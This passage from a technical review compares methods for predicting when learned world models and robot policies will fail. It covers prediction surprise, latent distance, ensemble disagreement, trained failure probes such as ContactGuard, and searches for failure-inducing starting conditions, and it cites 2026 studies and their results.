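Surprise can also be too small to notice. At 90 degrees, the pendulum network that learned the linear rule is off by only about 0.016 degrees after one step. Comparing each observation with a prediction made ten steps earlier raises the error to about 1.6 degrees, but the first such comparison isn't possible until a tenth of a second into the swing.

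### Distance from the training latents

Latent distance is how far a new latent state lies from its nearest neighbours among the stored encodings of the training data. Computing it requires no later observation, so it can flag a starting state before the model predicts anything from it. It is less suited to the later steps of a rollout, where predicted states can drift back towards familiar latent states, as in *Biased Dreams*.

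*RESETTLE* (2026) compared distance between features from V-JEPA, a video model, with a score based on disagreement in a robot policy's actions. The tests covered six kinds of change, such as new camera positions and backgrounds. For some changes, the distance alarm went off in a larger share of failed runs than successful ones, but the gap was never more than 23 percentage points. For one change, it went off slightly more often in successful runs. When the robot started from a different position, the distance alarm went off in 28% of failures and 17% of successes, while the disagreement alarm went off in 95% of failures and 25% of successes. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the distance threshold was set using successful runs and the disagreement threshold using training data.

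Latent distance has also been a weak predictor of error in neural force fields, the networks that chemists use to simulate atoms. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (2026) reports the rank correlation between latent distance and the error of one such network, MACE-MP-0, on seven benchmarks with each of two datasets. The 14 correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.40 and averaged 0.08. Two other uncertainty scores did little better on average.

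### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to give several models the same state and action and measure how much their predictions differ. Training several full simulators takes a lot of compute, so researchers often add a set of small predictors to one simulator. What their disagreement indicates depends on what they are trained to predict. *Biased Dreams* trains five predictors to predict the latent state inferred from the real next observation, while *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) trains ten to imitate the frozen simulator. The imitators will agree on the simulator's mistakes wherever they have plenty of examples, so their disagreement can indicate only unfamiliarity.

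*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) reports the best-controlled test of disagreement in a robot simulator. Singh tested RWM-U, which uses five predictors to simulate a four-legged robot, on ten 20-second recordings of the robot walking. In rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds, the predictors' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error. Errors usually grow during a rollout, so even a step counter would correlate with them, but disagreement ranked errors better than the counter at every length tested from 8 steps up. Retrained models gave the same result on recordings held out of their training. In a separate test on 70 shorter stretches, disagreement also did better than a second baseline, the size of the predicted change in state. Singh did not compare disagreement with latent distance.

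The disagreement between the five predictors was far too small as an estimate of their error. If it were an accurate standard deviation and the errors followed a bell curve, 68% of errors would fall within it, but at 100 steps only 4.6% did. One reason is that the predictors share 89% of their parameters. Another is that RWM-U feeds the average of their predictions back to all of them, so their individual errors can't accumulate separately. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own output, the proportion of errors within the disagreement rose to 33%.

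Multiplying the disagreement by a constant would not solve this, because the necessary factor grew from 6.6 at one step to 31 at 100 steps. An engineer can still use the ranking alone to set a useful alarm threshold, but if a planner uses the disagreement as a safety margin, the margin will be far too small.

All of Singh's recordings show one robot with one gait on flat ground, so they don't test unfamiliar conditions. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) does test them. Disagreement tracked error when the actions came from the task's policy (rank correlation 0.678), but hardly at all when they were random (0.027). Adding a score for closeness to the training data improved the overall ranking of predictions by error.

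For force fields, too, *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between the models in an ensemble often levelled off or fell under new conditions while the errors grew. *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (2026) offers the explanation that models trained on the same data, often with the same architecture, can make similar mistakes on unfamiliar arrangements of atoms.

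### Unfamiliar inputs and failures

Latent distance and disagreement mainly measure novelty, which doesn't always lead to failure. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) tested Pi0, a policy that controls a robot from images and instructions. On one set of tasks, Pi0 succeeded in 79% of attempts under normal conditions, 86% under changed lighting and 26% when the robot started in a different position. Some of the lighting tests used only a few scenes, so the increase may be due to chance, but the new lighting clearly did far less harm than the new starting position.

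Failures can also follow familiar inputs. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, report that another robot policy, OpenVLA, failed in 43 of 100 episodes with unaltered images and in none of 100 episodes with shifted colours. The second result suggests that unfamiliar inputs can be harmless, but it would be odd for a colour shift to remove every failure, so the experiment may be faulty.

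The three signals differ most clearly when networks trained on a pendulum with a short rod are tested on one with a longer rod. If the networks receive only the angle and velocity, small swings of the longer pendulum give them inputs just like those in training. The latent distance is therefore close to zero and the networks agree with one another, yet they all predict swings that are too fast. Only surprise can reveal the problem, and only after the motion has begun to differ from the prediction.

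### A failure probe before the grasp

Instead of measuring novelty, one can train a probe on examples of success and failure. Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi (2026), in *ContactGuard*, did this for a two-armed robot that picks up cups, boxes, pencils and towels. Half a second before the gripper closes, a frozen encoder turns images from three cameras into a latent state of 384 numbers. A simulator rolls this state forward for 30 steps under the actions that the robot's policy has already planned, reaching half a second after the grasp. A linear probe then computes

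P(failure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·ẑ + b)))

where ẑ is the standardised predicted latent state. If the result exceeds a threshold, the robot stops before touching the object. The whole calculation takes about 22 milliseconds.

Zheng and colleagues trained the simulator on unlabelled recordings and collected about 250 labelled grasps for each task to develop the probe. They tested the frozen system in 50 live attempts per task. After an alarm, the robot paused for five seconds with its gripper open and then completed the grasp, which showed whether the alarm had been right.

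| Task | Failures detected | Successes wrongly flagged | AUROC, ContactGuard | AUROC, probe on current latent | AUROC, novelty score (RND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 22 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 0.960 | 0.829 | 0.875 |
| Box | 22 of 22 | 7 of 28 | 0.966 | 0.843 | 0.326 |
| Pencil | 19 of 22 | 3 of 28 | 0.930 | 0.833 | 0.657 |
| Towel | 19 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.763 |

RND learns only from successful grasps and scores how unusual a new grasp looks. On boxes, its AUROC was far below 0.5, so it usually scored successful grasps as more unusual than failed ones. FAIL-Detect, another detector that learns only from successes, had an AUROC of 0.284 on the same task.

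The comparison with the probe on the current latent state suggests that predicting the result of the grasp helps, but that probe also lacked the planned actions. A probe given both the current latent state and the actions, without a rollout, nearly matched ContactGuard on boxes (0.963) and towels (0.898). The rollout had a clearer advantage on cups and pencils, where this probe scored 0.875 and 0.833. With at most 25 failures per task, differences of a few hundredths could easily be due to chance.

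Zheng and colleagues also replaced the planned actions of successful grasps with actions from failed ones while keeping the images the same. The predicted probability of failure rose in 64% to 94% of cases, depending on the task, so the score depends on the actions. Substituting actions from another successful grasp would be a useful control, because those actions might also miss if the object was in a different place during that grasp.

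About half of the attempts in these tests failed. The table of alarms above uses the rates from the cup tests, so if only 2% of grasps failed, fewer than one alarm in five would be right. The thresholds ranged from 0.022 for boxes to 0.613 for towels, so an engineer would need labelled grasps to set one for a new task. The live attempts used the same tasks as the training data, so they don't show how well the probe would work under a deliberate shift.

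*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) needs no labelled failures because it trains a simulator only on normal runs of a two-armed robot. It uses the simulator's uncertainty as the warning score. The method distinguished failed runs from normal ones fast enough for real-time use, but like any novelty score, it depends on failures looking unusual.

Mahato and Ren tested a failure probe under a shift, but in a robot policy, not a simulator. They trained it on episodes where a black rectangle hid part of the image, to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. On new runs from the same starting positions, its AUROC was 0.972, but its average precision, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct across all thresholds, was only 0.352. When the camera image jittered instead, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

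At the chosen threshold, the probe also raised 3.32 warnings per episode on unaltered images. Some warnings may have been justified, since the policy often fails on those images too. Even so, a robot that stopped at every warning would rarely finish a task without interruption.

### Searching for failures in advance

Engineers can also look for failures before they use a model. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, searched for ordinary, valid starting conditions that make a frozen simulator's predictions fail. For LeWorldModel on Push-T, they defined 12,016 combinations of starting positions and goals, and each search could test 64 of them.

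The BasinLens method fits a statistical model to the errors measured so far and uses it to pick inputs whose error may be high. It also takes the worst inputs found and changes one setting at a time. BasinLens found an input whose error exceeded a fixed level in 54.7% of searches, compared with 10.9% for random testing. A standard search method without the one-setting changes succeeded in 40.6%, but the difference between it and BasinLens could be due to chance (p = 0.061). On Atari games, either random testing or the standard method did best.

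A search that keeps the largest errors will also pick up runs whose error was high by chance, so Shi and colleagues retested the selected inputs with new random seeds. Their average error was 1.311, a fairly small increase over the 1.186 for the environment's default start. Neighbouring inputs gave stronger evidence, with an average error of 1.252 around the worst inputs and 0.546 around randomly chosen ones. The failures therefore covered small regions instead of isolated points, and an engineer could collect more training data in such a region or set an alarm for it.

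This search needs the true outcome of every test, so it is direct testing rather than a forecast from the model's internals. It also doesn't estimate how often a robot would meet these conditions in use.

### When the probe fails

Shi and colleagues used a probe to read positions from LeWorldModel's predicted latent states so that they could express its errors in physical units. A large error could therefore come from the probe instead of the model. In one Two-Room case, changing only the agent's starting position raised the error in its predicted position from 13.2 to 89.0 pixels. The probe's own error rose only from 1.13 to 1.66 pixels, so they conclude that probe error alone can't explain the failure.

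That is good evidence that the probe isn't the main cause, but it doesn't rule the probe out if the check used latent states of real images. A predicted latent state may contain the right position in a form the probe wasn't trained on. The decoder in Shah and Shrestha's experiments had a similar problem with latent states from long rollouts. Shi and colleagues avoided using a probe for another simulator, DINO-WM, by measuring error in the latent features directly, but such errors are harder to relate to physical distances. Zheng and colleagues avoided part of the problem by training ContactGuard's probe on predicted latent states from the start.

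A shift can also make a probe fail on latent states of real observations. Ruiz and colleagues trained linear probes to read positions from Pi0's activations under normal conditions, then tested them under seven kinds of change, including new camera positions and sensor noise. Many R² values fell below −1. For the position of the object being handled, the median R² was −1.32 in the features that combine images and language, and −3.33 in those Pi0 uses to produce actions. An R² of −3.33 means the squared error is more than four times what it would be if the probe always predicted the average position.

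Probes fitted to data from the new conditions recovered much of the accuracy, so the activations still contained information about position that the old probes could no longer decode. Ruiz and colleagues fitted all the probes without a penalty on large weights, which may have made the probes more fragile.

A warning probe could fail in the same way. Suppose moving the camera adds 2 to w·ẑ + b for every grasp. A grasp with a predicted failure probability of 0.20 would now score 0.65, above ContactGuard's threshold of 0.487 for cups. The order of the scores, and therefore the AUROC, would stay the same, but the robot would stop before many grasps that would have succeeded. Correcting the offset would require data from the new camera position.
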